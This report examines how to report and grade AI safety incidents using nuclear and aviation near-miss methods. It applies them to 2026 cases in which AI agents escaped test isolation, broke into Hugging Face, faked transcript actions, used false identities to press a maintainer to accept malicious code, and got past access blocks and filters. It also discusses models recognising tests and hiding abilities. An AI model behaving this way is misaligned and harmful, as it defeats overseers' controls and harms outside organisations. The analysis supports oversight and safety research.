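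Ortega objects to the OECD's phrase "could plausibly lead to" because it gives a company's response team no clear way to decide what to report. For example, the team might have no water expert on call when it learns of a plan to use the company's system against a water treatment plant. Under his proposal, the developer would have worked out much of this before release. But Ortega doesn't specify how much evidence "weakens" a claim, so someone would still have to decide. He acknowledges that developers would have a reason to make as few claims as possible, and suggests that the government review each case before release.

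The strongest feature of Ortega's proposal is that it would cover many degraded conditions. If the argument relied on a monitor that the developer found had been off for a week, the claim would be weaker even though nothing had happened. Nuclear plants already report such faults. In one of his examples, a plant told the NRC in 2024 that its secondary containment, which helps keep radioactive material in after a meltdown, had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

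Ortega's reporting duty begins only when a developer releases a model to the public. GovAI would extend mandatory reports to near misses and to events during training, testing and internal use. This wider scope fits the events of 2026 better, since several happened during tests. But developers run many tests meant to provoke dangerous behaviour, so a broad rule could overwhelm the recipient with reports. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious near misses, rules on which data developers must keep, and checks that they make repairs.

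One way to limit the number of reports is to combine events with a shared cause. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* cites EU rules under which financial companies add up related computer failures with the same root cause when deciding whether they are serious enough to report. Under a similar rule for AI, twenty small escapes through one faulty filter would count as a single reportable problem. An analyst would still need the number of escapes to know how often the filter failed.

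Reports from large developers also miss events involving models that anyone can download and run. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent reporting of these events. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of a downloaded model may have no logs of what it did, so the evidence would have to come from the people who ran it or from its targets.

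*Beyond Training* (2026) summarises an argument by Chatzipanagiotis that the EU should separate AI reports from legal liability and set up independent investigators, as aviation has done. The paper warns that if one body has several of these roles, companies may suppress reports or regulators may politicise them. As a recipient of reports, NIST would be closer to NASA's position in aviation than DIGIT would, because NIST doesn't regulate AI companies and DIGIT belongs to a department that enforces the law.

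A neutral body cannot investigate an AI event without the developer's help. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell and colleagues, 2025) lists what investigators need: logs of what the agent did, access to the system and its documentation, and details of the tools the agent used. The developer may be the only one with some of this information, such as the agent's written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers either include it in the incident report or keep it for investigators who request it. Keeping it is the minimum, because nobody can reconstruct a deleted log if a similar event makes it important years later.

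### Trade secrets, lawsuits and attackers

Developers have reason to dislike all of these proposals, since a full report might reveal how they build their models. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. It cites EU aviation law as a counterexample, which combines compulsory reports with the removal of names and protection from punishment. It also suggests different levels of detail for reports meant for the public, for technical reproduction and for courts.

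Reports will be harder to anonymise in AI than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so a description of an unusual event may be enough to identify the company. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that very narrow categories can reveal who filed a report. Combining categories would protect the company, but an analyst might then be unable to tell a monitor that failed from one that the event never reached. Producing a confidential version for investigators and a less detailed one for the public would avoid most of this conflict.

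Legal liability is a more serious obstacle. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help someone suing it. The *National Law Review* article advises companies to have lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, so that some of the findings may stay out of court. That advice makes sense for each company but could keep the most useful details from everyone else. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* therefore proposes a "safe harbor" that would protect developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, and GovAI recommends testing such arrangements.

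A safe harbour could go too far if it let a careless company escape responsibility by filing a report. An AI law could exclude crimes and accidents from protection, as aviation's rules do. It could also protect only the report, so that a court could still obtain the underlying logs. Some companies would still be reluctant to report, but victims would not lose their evidence.

A report could also help attackers by describing a weakness that the developer hasn't fixed. Developers can share such details privately first. Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but says it is unclear how the companies use the agreement. Secrecy is easiest to justify before the weakness is fixed. After that, the developer could publish which kind of barrier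 failed and what stopped the event, while leaving out the exact method.

### The fields that a score needs

Suppose a coding agent finds a working password during an internal test and tries to log in to a customer's server. A monitor misses the attempt, but a network filter blocks it. The table shows an invented report that would let an analyst score this event with the nuclear and aviation methods.

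| Field | Entry in the invented report | Why a score needs it |
|---|---|---|
| End state | Theft of the customer's data | Fixes the accident to which the analyst measures closeness |
| Initiating event | The agent found a password; nobody told it to use it | Marks the start of the sequence |
| Setting | Internal test; model version, tools and permissions | Shows which barriers applied |
| Dates | Happened 3 May, found 20 May, reported 22 May | Shows how long faults lasted |
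| Failed barriers | The monitor judged the attempt harmless | The analyst treats these failures as certain |
| Stopping barrier | A network filter installed to block such traffic | Separates a working safeguard from luck |
| Remaining barriers | A second login check, not reached and not tested | An accident required these to fail too |
| Shared weaknesses | The monitor used the same model as the agent | Shows which barriers might fail together |
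| Test record | The filter blocked 198 of 200 similar attempts | Gives an estimate of its failure rate |
| Exposure | 40,000 similar test runs that month | Shows how often the event happens |
| Other faults | The filter's alarm was off for two days | Reveals overlapping problems |
| Changes since | The developer replaced the monitor | Shows whether old figures still apply |

The developer should say what evidence supports each entry and mark anything it has assumed. An agent's own account is weak evidence. The federal practices advise verifying key facts and cross-checking them with models from a different family. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company recommends using logs from the system that the agent tried to enter, because the agent did not write them. This advice may benefit the co-founder's company,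 but it is sound. Here, the customer's server could confirm that no login attempt arrived.

From these entries, an analyst could estimate the filter's failure rate as 2 in 200, or 1 in 100. If the second login check would have let the agent in one time in 20, and the two barriers fail independently, the chance of theft after the monitor's failure was 1 in 2,000. If the check didn't work at all, the chance was 1 in 100. None of the current laws requires the developer to report whether the check would have worked, although this changes the score by a factor of 20.

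## How would the AI incidents of 2026 be graded?

Between June and September 2026, AI agents entered nonpublic parts of an Australian government website, broke into the AI company Hugging Face, tried to get malicious code accepted into public software, and got past a network filter at OpenAI. If an accident is defined as unauthorised entry to another organisation's systems, the Australian and Hugging Face incidents were accidents rather than near misses. The attempt to add malicious code ended harmlessly because a stranger refused the code. Grading the OpenAI incident would require more detail about what the agent did after passing the filter.

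Nobody appears to have published a formal grade for any of these events, so the grades in this section are this report's own illustrations. For each grade, the assessor chooses an end state, names the initiating event, and classes each barrier as failed, stopping, remaining or unknown, much as the European aviation scheme does. The assessor then judges whether a safeguard or luck ended the event. A safeguard that staff had switched off for a test counts as failed because, like a generator that is out for maintenance, it gives no protection.

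### Which accident should the grade measure?

Nuclear analysts can use core damage as their end state. It is easier to define than harm to the public and usually precedes it. AI has no agreed equivalent, and which events count as near misses depends on the end state chosen.

| Possible end state | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its operator's limits | The operator's logs can show it | Puts trivial and grave events together |
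| An agent gets into an outside organisation's nonpublic systems | The organisation can check its own records | Leaves out harm by other routes, such as deceiving people |
| Serious harm to people, property or infrastructure | Matches most reporting laws | Depends on many barriers that no event has tested |
| A catastrophe with many deaths | Matters most | Nobody has a record of the path that leads to it |

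The second is the most like core damage. An agent inside someone else's systems may not have hurt anyone yet, but it is in a position to, and people outside the AI company can confirm that it got in. Most of the grades here are therefore based on the second.

Even this definition leaves borderline cases. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes agents that found the leaked credentials of some Hugging Face users in May and used them to create a repository on the site. The agents had misused those users' accounts but had not yet entered Hugging Face's own systems.

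An assessor should choose the end state before looking at how the event turned out. In its report on the July break-in, OpenAI emphasises that the event had no impact on its customer data or products. If the end state is harm to OpenAI's customers, the event looks well contained, even though the agents had broken into a different company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran agents on a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym, with the usual filters on hacking switched off and no direct internet access. The set included 198 exercises that no model had ever solved, and agents given these looked for ways to cheat. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

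The initiating event came on 8 July, when agents reached the internet. They tried to get information about the test from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. From 11 July they ran code on 41 of its production machines, gained administrator-level access to one cluster of computers and downloaded four private code repositories. The incident had therefore reached the end state, entry to an outside organisation's systems.

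OpenAI had meant to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. Both barriers depended on a shared server that supplied the agents with software, and the agents misused it to get around both. An assessor would therefore have been wrong to count the barriers as two independent layers. OpenAI now accepts that it needs several controls that don't depend on each other.

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three people to investigate the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 700 agents involved. The attack ended in two stages. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they think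 an outside process probably killed the agents. They found no sign that anyone did this to stop the attack.

Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's AI-assisted detection with first revealing the attack. This safeguard limited the damage but came too late to prevent a break-in. About 58 hours passed between the first confirmed leak from a production machine and the last action that Hugging Face recovered. The leak happened on a Saturday, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

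### What outsiders confirmed

There is good evidence for the break-in. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which the company matched against its own platform's logs. Wijk and colleagues studied about 1,300 transcripts covering most of the agents that had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate.

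The investigation had limited independence. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the published report, although the investigators say that, apart from the removals they noted, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, some of which contained actions that the original agents had faked. They also say that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators affected some of their editing choices.

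The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI's account of its earlier alerts and of events inside its own systems after 13 July therefore lacks the same outside support, as does its claim that its present system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Wijk and colleagues thought the filters OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this.

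Neither safeguard improves the grade, because one was off and the other was not yet monitoring these tests. As at a nuclear plant, a monitor added afterwards may make the next accident less likely, but it does not change the grade for this incident.

### The same event with a different end state

If the end state is instead altered Hugging Face software reaching the company's users, the event was a near miss. On 13 July, agents used a stolen key to open a draft change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories. The draft set off an automatic process that sent the agents a signal. OpenAI reports that the draft was closed and that nothing from it reached the live product.

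| | Entry to Hugging Face's systems | Altered software reaches users |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | Agents reached the internet | Agents gained the power to propose code |
| Failed barriers | OpenAI's isolation of the agents; Hugging Face's defences | The same, and control of the key |
| Stopping barrier | None in time | Unknown |
| Remaining barriers | None | Code review and release checks, both unknown |
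| Illustrative grade | Accident | Near miss, cause of escape undetermined |

OpenAI does not say who closed the draft. If a Hugging Face employee rejected it, a safeguard worked. If the agent closed it because it had finished its experiment, no safeguard stopped it, and users' safety depended on what the agent did next. Hugging Face could settle this from its records. It could also say whether anyone would have had to approve the change before release, which would show how much protection remained.

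Both grades are correct, and a report should give both. A reader who saw only the second might conclude that nothing serious had happened.

### The near miss that came first

The break-in had its own precursor on 26 June, when agents in an earlier ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the shared server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

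The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic made the server unavailable late on 4 July. The outage led to an investigation that found the intrusion. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weakness the agents had used. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

If the end state is entry to an outside organisation's systems, the events up to 5 July were a lucky escape. The isolation had failed, and the alert also counts as a failure because the European scheme treats a warning system as working only if people obey it. Responders found the intrusion because the agents accidentally caused a crash. Agents that had not caused one might have kept their access for longer.

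Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI agrees that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. The leaders responsible for the response did not understand the importance of the message board at the time. But responders already knew on 5 July that agents had taken over a server. They fixed the weakness that the agents had used, but the agents still tended to search for such weaknesses when the tests resumed.

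### The Medicare portal

Much less evidence is available about the Australian case. According to the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines on 18 June. It reportedly got past repeated access blocks and entered nonpublic areas of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI learned of this only in August.

The initiating event was the agent's decision to keep trying after the website had refused it access. If the report is right, the blocks failed and the end state occurred, so the event was an accident. If one method got the agent past all of the "repeated" blocks, they were a single barrier rather than several.

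It is unclear what ended the access. The agent may have found what it was searching for, run out of time or met a block it could not get past. OpenAI's own detection was not the stopping barrier, because the entry happened in June and OpenAI did not discover it until August.

The grade is again less certain for a more serious end state, such as the exposure of private information, because an assessor would need to know what the nonpublic areas contained and what the agent copied. The database lists Services Australia, the government agency concerned, as harmed. This outside classification fits the view that entry was itself a harm, but it does not show that anyone's information leaked.

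### The maintainer who said no

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before and after release. In July it ran two hacking challenges 122 times with seven models. It gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters on hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

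In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It created false identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. In a separate incident, a member of the public who suspected that some code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment built for that purpose.

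The end state here is malicious code getting into the public project. That did not happen, so the event was a near miss. The initiating event was the agent's decision to go outside the challenge. Difficult tasks may have encouraged this, as at OpenAI. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions, so fixing the instructions would not have removed the danger.

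Several barriers were missing. AISI had not restricted where the agents could go on the internet, told them to leave real people alone or set up monitoring designed to follow the tests as they ran. Mythos 5's own training was a partial barrier. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reports AISI's finding that some of the model's internal guardrails kept it from hacking more extensively. They did not stop it from trying to deceive the maintainer.

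On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found the malicious code and ended the wider campaign by stopping every run within an hour of the alert. The response was quick and effective, but an agent that used only the ordinary internet access it already had might have continued unnoticed.

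AISI says it has found no resulting harm, but that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". GitHub has confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service. AISI planned an independent review by METR, which would help because most of the public account comes from the organisation that ran the tests.

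### The training run that OpenAI stopped

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter. OpenAI stopped the run, apparently through a human decision. These details are enough only to begin grading the incident as a precursor to entry into an outside organisation's systems.

The stop would count as a safeguard that worked if an alarm designed to catch such behaviour had triggered it while the agent was still active. It would count for much less if the agent had already finished, or if someone had noticed the activity by chance. More barriers would have remained if the agent had tried to enter a well-protected system than if it had tried to enter an unprotected one.

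An assessor can judge the response against OpenAI's August report, which set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after the company's monitors surfaced concerning activity. Responders paged about a severe alert were expected to pause the work if they could not rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. A log of when the agent passed the filter, the alarm sounded and the run stopped would show whether that system worked. Without those times, "undetermined" is a better grade than "success" or "luck".

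### The grades together

"Entry" in this table means entry to an outside organisation's nonpublic systems.

| Event and end state | Failed barriers | Stopping barrier | Remaining barriers | Illustrative grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's server, June to 5 July: entry | Isolation; an alert that did not lead to a stop | A crash that exposed the intrusion | Outsiders' own defences, unknown | Lucky escape |
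| Hugging Face, July: entry | Isolation; Hugging Face's defences | None in time | None | Accident |
| Hugging Face, July: altered software reaches users | The same, and control of a key | Unknown | Review and release checks, unknown | Near miss, undetermined |
| Medicare portal, June: entry | Access blocks, reportedly | None in time | None | Accident, provisional |
| AISI's tests, July: malicious code gets into public software | Controls on the test; part of the model's training | The maintainer's refusal | Later checks by the project, unknown | Lucky escape for AISI |
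| OpenAI's training run, September: entry | Network filter | OpenAI's decision to stop, if the agent was still active | Unknown | Undetermined |

Four of the six rows contain at least one "unknown". Most of these entries are for barriers that the event never reached, and the people responsible for those barriers could often test them. For example, the project that refused the malicious code could work out whether a second person would have checked it before release.

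### Does a stranger's refusal count as a barrier?

The maintainer's refusal stopped the malicious code, so it was a barrier. It was also a safeguard from the project's point of view, because projects review proposed changes partly to keep bad code out. Similarly, assessors in aviation schemes count a swerve that avoids a collision, even if another airline's crew made it.

AISI had much less right to rely on the maintainer than aviation has to rely on pilots. Pilots train for emergencies under common rules, but AISI had not chosen this maintainer, did not know how carefully the project reviewed code, and had not warned anyone that an agent might approach them. The INES manual requires an alarm to be shown to be reliable, and AISI could not have shown that a stranger was.

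An agent can also look for a weaker reviewer. Suppose, with invented figures, that each maintainer rejects malicious code 95 per cent of the time and an agent approaches 20 projects. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one project accepts the code is about 64 per cent. The agent in AISI's test also tried to weaken the barrier directly by using false identities to pressure the reviewer, and few barriers in a nuclear plant face anything similar.

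The best solution is to record the refusal as the stopping barrier and grade the event separately for each organisation. The project had a safeguard that worked, but AISI was lucky, because its own controls had let the agent reach the maintainer. With a single grade, either AISI would get credit for the maintainer's care or the refusal would be counted as luck.

The same kind of barrier may soon face more attempts. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

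### Does late discovery count as detection?

Detection, like a repair at a nuclear plant, can act as a barrier only if it comes in time to prevent the end state. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it, so OpenAI's detection failed as a barrier to the break-in.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and warned Hugging Face. The warning could have prevented later harm by stopping someone from using the credentials again, but Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, so its detection was the barrier that mattered.

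An alert can also come in time but fail because people respond too slowly. On 19 July, a tool flagged unusual activity by agents inside OpenAI's own systems at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of an underlying machine. If the end state is the theft of those secrets, the alert did not prevent it, although the response did keep the agents from retaining their access.

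In another case, the discovery came late but may have been in time. Starting on 9 July, agents replaced a trusted file on OpenAI's shared server with their own version. A test machine could have run the false file if it had started or restarted at the wrong time. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did so before the company shut off the agents' access to the server, starting on 20 July. This resembles a degraded condition at a nuclear plant, in that luck had protected the machines until the discovery ended the danger.

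Calling late detection a failure could discourage companies from searching their old records, since a company that never looked for the Medicare event would have had nothing to report. The reporting rules should therefore reward the search, for example with legal protection for the report. The grade should not change, because its purpose is to describe the barriers as they stood on 18 June.

### Why the published judgements differ

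Informal judgements of these events seem to conflict. Californian officials did not require a report of the Hugging Face break-in, but one of the METR report's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot".

Much of the difference comes from which end state is being considered. California's law is mostly about serious harm, and the break-in apparently caused none, whereas calling it a warning shot means that something worse is to come. The two views are compatible, since an event can fall short of a legal definition of harm and still reveal a path to a much larger accident. They would be easier to compare if each came with a description of the accident in question and the barriers that still stood in the way.

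## Can the probabilities be estimated for AI systems?

A grade such as "lucky escape" does not specify whether the chance of an accident was 1 in 2 or 1 in 2,000. To estimate that chance, an analyst needs to know how the event could have continued and how often each barrier fails. Nuclear analysts have plant models and failure records, but AI analysts have no agreed models and few records, and the systems they study may change before anyone finishes testing them.

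### What a precursor programme needs

Sattison reviewed 24 years of the NRC's programme and listed the conditions for a good precursor programme. It needs a steady supply of data and a way to get more detail about an event. A recognised authority in the industry should own it. Its criteria for choosing events should stay the same from year to year. Risk assessment in the industry must be mature enough for analysts to trust that they have identified the potential accident sequences.

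AI doesn't fully meet any of these conditions. Most AI reporting laws set the threshold at serious harm, and the reports go to several offices with different criteria. Trade secrets and fear of repercussions, which Sattison wanted programmes to address, still give AI developers reasons not to report. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts where participants called for an independent body to share such information and cited NASA's aviation reporting scheme as an example.

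The NRC's programme did not meet some of these conditions for years. Its staff changed the criteria for choosing events several times between the mid-1980s and 1993. They skipped the events of 1982 and 1983 to catch up with newer ones, and didn't finish analysing the skipped events until 1997. For 1990 they identified 28 precursors and set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or there was too little information about them.

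The programme still helped identify serious events, so an AI programme could also start with rough scores for its best-documented events, as long as nobody used the scores to claim that AI was becoming safer or more dangerous.

### Can anyone draw the event trees?

Jackson and colleagues found no consensus among AI researchers on whether to map the paths to an accident with event trees or one of several alternatives. Computer security specialists can start from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the steps that attackers take, but nothing equivalent exists for AI systems that escape human control.

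The probabilities are hard to estimate partly because an AI model doesn't divide into parts as a power grid does. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that engineers can break a grid down into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates. This method works badly for a neural network. An AI system can also find ways to fail that the analysis left out, much as OpenAI's agents found a new way onto the internet after the company had blocked an earlier weakness.

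Wisakanto and colleagues produced a workbook to help assessors look for such paths. It covers a system's capabilities, its knowledge, its means of acting and the areas of society it could affect. The assessor imagines each of these in turn at its highest plausible level, with the others held fixed, and considers what harm becomes possible. The resulting report card puts likelihood and severity in broad bands because there is too little data for exact probabilities. The workbook favours breadth over depth, so it is better suited to finding paths that an event tree has left out than to calculating the probability of one path.

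*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk by multiplying how often a dangerous sequence of events starts, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm it would cause. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the estimated harm was higher when attackers had the best AI systems of the time than when they used little or no AI. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

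*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Experts estimate the probabilities when historical data are scarce. The network can represent one weakness that affects several barriers, but each additional yes-or-no cause of an event doubles the number of probabilities needed, so an event with ten causes needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues add that a standard network can't directly represent feedback, as when a defender's response changes what an attacker tries next.

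All of these methods estimate future risk, which is harder than scoring an event that has already happened. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the workbook method multiplies three probabilities:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

In a near miss, the system has already shown the capability and used it dangerously, so the first two probabilities are 1. The analyst only has to estimate the chance of harm from that point, for one system with known safeguards. An event tree with only a few branches may be enough.

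A missing branch would still make the score too low. Analysts can partly correct for this by adding a branch for "some other route" and stating its probability, so that readers can see how much it affects the score.

The risk models used to score near misses are also hard to check. Researchers normally compare a model with real events, but Jackson and colleagues note that the catastrophes in question haven't happened and that near misses are poorly documented. Better incident reports would therefore improve both the models and the scores.

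### Failure rates that expire

Few AI safeguards have a long record, but developers can test them much faster than a nuclear plant can test its equipment. A plant that tested a generator once a month would need about 25 years to collect the 299 successes needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 100. A developer can run 299 simulated attacks on a monitor at once, although the attacks must differ enough to count as separate tests.

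Test results apply only to the conditions tested. Suppose a monitor misses 1 per cent of dangerous actions in tests that use only short tasks. In real use, 5 per cent of dangerous actions occur during very long tasks, and the monitor misses half of those. Its real miss rate is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 3.5 per cent. Jackson and colleagues say that developers design most tests to be repeatable and easy to compare, and often simplify the conditions. Replaying a real near miss partly avoids this problem because its conditions actually occurred.

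AI models also change within months, so old failure rates go out of date. Nuclear plants change too, and the NRC's analysts began crediting added equipment and procedures when they scored the events of 1992. They later visited the risk staff at each plant to improve the risk models. Sattison's rule is to update a risk model to match the plant but keep its scope and level of detail the same, since otherwise a score may change only because the method did.

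In the 1980s, the NRC's analysts also grouped similar plants into classes, because one plant produced too little data for a confident estimate and an industry-wide average hid important differences between plants. For the same reasons, AI analysts could group systems that use the same safeguards.

These practices are harder to apply to AI. A plant that replaces a pump can usually keep using the records for its other equipment, but retraining a model may change anything it does, including how well it monitors other models. Suppose an old monitor missed 2 of 200 dangerous actions and its replacement missed 3 of 50. Combining the records gives a miss rate of 2 per cent, but the new monitor's record alone gives 6 per cent.

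The record of a network filter or a backup system is likely to stay valid longer than a model's, because retraining the model doesn't change them. But a more capable agent may put more strain on them, so developers should rerun the same tests whenever they replace a model. Workshop participants generally agreed that analysts should update a risk model after a major change, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, and not just on fixed dates.

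### When failures aren't random

A failure rate from ordinary tests can be far too low when a capable AI system is involved. Unlike a diesel generator, the system may be able to distinguish a test from a real emergency, and it may also know how a safeguard works.

Suppose a filter blocks 99 of the 100 possible routes out of a network. An agent that tries one route at random gets out 1 per cent of the time, while an agent that tries 50 different routes gets out half the time, although the filter is the same.

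A model's ability to recognise tests can also distort the figures. Suppose a model takes a dangerous action in 1 per cent of real cases, but recognises nine tests in ten and never takes the action in those. Testers would see the action in only 0.1 per cent of tests, a tenth of the real rate.

Security analysts already estimate risks from opponents who choose what to do. In a method called FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), they separately estimate how often attackers will try, how vulnerable the target is and how large the loss would be. In the cyberattack study, Murray and colleagues used separate scenarios for attackers at five levels, from amateurs to the most capable state organisations. The chance of success at each step depended on whether the previous step succeeded and on how capable the attacker's AI was.

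An analyst could score a near miss in the same way, with separate probabilities for an agent that doesn't know about the safeguard, one that does, and one that is looking for a way around it. Testers could estimate the last probability by telling the agent about the safeguard and giving it many attempts to get around it. If the logs don't show which kind of agent was involved, safety decisions should use the highest of the three.

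This approach doesn't work if the model hides its abilities during tests, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't solve that problem. Jackson and colleagues also warn that existing security methods were designed for human attackers, whose characteristics are fairly stable. AI systems improve too quickly for that assumption to hold.

### How much do experts disagree?

Where there are no test results, analysts have to ask experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot on one step of a cyberattack. The researchers told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25 per cent chance of developing malicious software without AI. The experts then estimated the group's chance with the help of language models that could solve increasingly difficult hacking puzzles.

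Seven experts, split into two groups, completed the exercise. For the easiest puzzle, their first estimates ranged from 25 to 75 per cent, but after discussion all seven estimates were between 25.5 and 30 per cent. For the next puzzle, the groups still differed after discussion, with everyone in one group between 35 and 45 per cent and everyone in the other at 27 or 28 per cent.

The experts with higher estimates thought a model with strong technical skills would greatly help criminals who lacked them. The experts with lower estimates thought real attacks were much messier than puzzles. The researchers left two of the seven experts out of their main results for misinterpreting the question. For a model that could solve the hardest puzzles, the remaining estimates of the criminals' chance of success were 40 to 65 per cent.

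The gap between 28 and 45 per cent is a factor of about 1.6, and such gaps multiply along a chain of steps. If two experts differed by that factor at each of five steps, their final answers would differ by a factor of about ten.

In the later study of cyberattacks, researchers asked nine experts for 50 estimates each about one ransomware scenario. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert's estimate of the number of attackers with AI was a third of the number the researchers had supplied for attackers without it.

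An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's has reason to be less certain. The researchers therefore checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their guesses were further from the group average. The correlation ran from 0.08, which is almost no relationship, to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

The researchers also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts. Its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. In some comparisons, the human experts predicted an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the model did. Language models provide cheap estimates, but Jackson and colleagues object that it is circular to assess AI systems with estimates from the same kind of system.

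Both studies were small and led by researchers at the same organisation, SaferAI. Their questions concerned criminals who use AI, not the safeguards around an AI agent. The studies also don't show that AI is uniquely hard to judge, since nuclear experts' scores for the Browns Ferry fire differed by a factor of more than 100. In the pilot, asking for numbers revealed what the two groups disagreed about, which was useful because researchers could then test whether skill at puzzles carries over to real attacks.

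### A small AI event tree

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to free up storage space, and the agent tries to delete a live database of customer records. A monitor classifies the command as harmless, but a permission check blocks it. The end state being assessed is permanent loss of the records. The figures in this example are invented.

As in the nuclear method, the analyst treats the monitor's failure as certain but gives the permission check its ordinary failure probability, 0.01. If the check blocks the agent, the agent has a 0.01 chance of finding another way to delete the database. The block also alerts staff, who have a 0.2 chance of being too late to stop the deletion. If the agent deletes the database, there is a 0.05 chance that the company can't restore it from a backup.

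| After the monitor has failed | Probability | Customer records |
|---|---|---|
| The check works and the agent finds no other way | 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 | Safe |
| The check works, the agent finds another way and staff stop it | 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.00792 | Safe |
| The check works, the agent finds another way, staff are too late and the backup works | 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.001881 | Restored |
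| The check works, the agent finds another way, staff are too late and the backup fails | 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.000099 | Lost |
| The check fails and the backup works | 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 | Restored |
| The check fails and the backup fails | 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 | Lost |

The probabilities of the two paths that end in loss add up to about 0.0006, or 6 in 10,000. The next table shows how this total changes if one input is ten times lower or higher and the others stay the same.

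| Uncertain input | Chance of loss in 10,000 if the input is ten times lower | As estimated | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The permission check fails (0.01) | 1.5 | 6 | 51 |
| The agent finds another way (0.01) | 5.1 | 6 | 15 |
| The backup fails (0.05) | 0.6 | 6 | 60 |

The backup matters most because both paths to a loss depend on it. A failure probability of 0.5 would be realistic if the agent's account could delete the backup too. Uncertainty about the backup alone could put the score anywhere from 0.6 to 60 in 10,000. The company could narrow this range by checking who can delete the backup and trying to restore the database from it.

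The chance that the agent finds another way is probably the hardest input to measure, but multiplying it by ten raises the chance of a loss only 2.5 times. The effect is this small because the permission check is fairly weak. If the check failed only once in 10,000 times, the chance of a loss would be about 1 in 10,000, and roughly 95 per cent of that would come from the agent finding another way. An agent's ability to get around ordinary safeguards can therefore account for more of the remaining risk as those safeguards improve.

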